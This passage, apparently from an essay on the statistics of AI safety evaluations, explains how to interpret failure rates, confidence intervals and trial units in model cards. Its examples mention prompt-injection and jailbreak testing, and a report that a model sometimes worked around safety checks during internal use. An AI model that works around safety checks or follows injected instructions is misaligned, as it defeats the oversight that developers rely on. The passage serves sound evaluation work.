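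Another result in the OpenAI card has the same ambiguity as the Claude 2 example. The security company Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions in documents and web pages could hijack the model. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5%. The success rate for a single attempt would be 0.6% if every attempt had the same chance of success, but 8.5% if each scenario always or never succeeded. OpenAI's chart resolves the ambiguity by also showing the single-attempt rate.

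OpenAI is careful about zero counts. In one test, the model never attacked services that the evaluators had planted as a temptation during difficult hacking exercises. The company warns that this is limited evidence because there were only two such services. Even if the two were a random sample, the result would rule out only that the model would attack more than 78% of such services.

OpenAI gives 95% intervals for a fixed set of prompts designed to defeat the model's safety training. Other AI models wrote those prompts, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. Prompts by the same attacker are probably related, so intervals that treat them as independent would be too narrow if applied to new attackers.

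Other companies' cards contain rates that are harder to interpret. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety checks during internal use, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The summary doesn't give a count beside this figure. Nine cases in 100,000 would have a 95% interval of 0.004% to 0.017%, which extends well above 0.01%, while 900 cases in 10 million would have an interval of 0.0084% to 0.0096%. The rate also depends on the unit. If an agent's task takes 100 completions and each case occurs in a different task, 0.01% of completions is 1% of tasks.

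Google DeepMind states in *Gemini 3.8 Flash* that it expects its automated safety results to vary, so it has people review flagged content. The reviewers found that the apparent losses in safety were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious, so someone reading only the automated score would overestimate the problem. Google DeepMind had also improved its evaluations, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those in earlier model cards.

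### Facts needed to interpret a failure count

Kaur proposes a reporting form with 22 entries, including the statistical power of the test and the distance between the test prompts and real use. A reader can avoid the largest errors with fewer facts, and the table pairs each of these with a mistake from an earlier example.

| Fact | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact numbers of failures and trials | Nine failures in 100,000 look as precise as 900 in 10 million |
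| What counts as a trial | Readers take Claude 2's rate per prompt for a rate per response |
| Number of different prompts, and draws on each | 100,000 clean trials on 100 prompts seem to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 |
| How the evaluator chose the prompts | A test without "one part water" misses 86% of a model's failures on the sugar problem |
| Temperature and random seeds | 100 workers with the same seed turn 10,000 trials into an apparent million |
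| Treatment of unfinished trials | A time limit that stops half of the failing trials halves the measured rate |
| The judge's false-alarm rate | A system that fails once in 100,000 trials appears to fail once in 1,000 |
| Model version and test dates | A test in mid-August underestimates a server fault that is 20 times as common by the end of the month |

If every prompt has the same number of draws, readers can estimate the intraclass correlation from a list of failure counts for the prompts with at least one failure, so developers don't have to calculate it. For Claude 2, that list would have contained four numbers.
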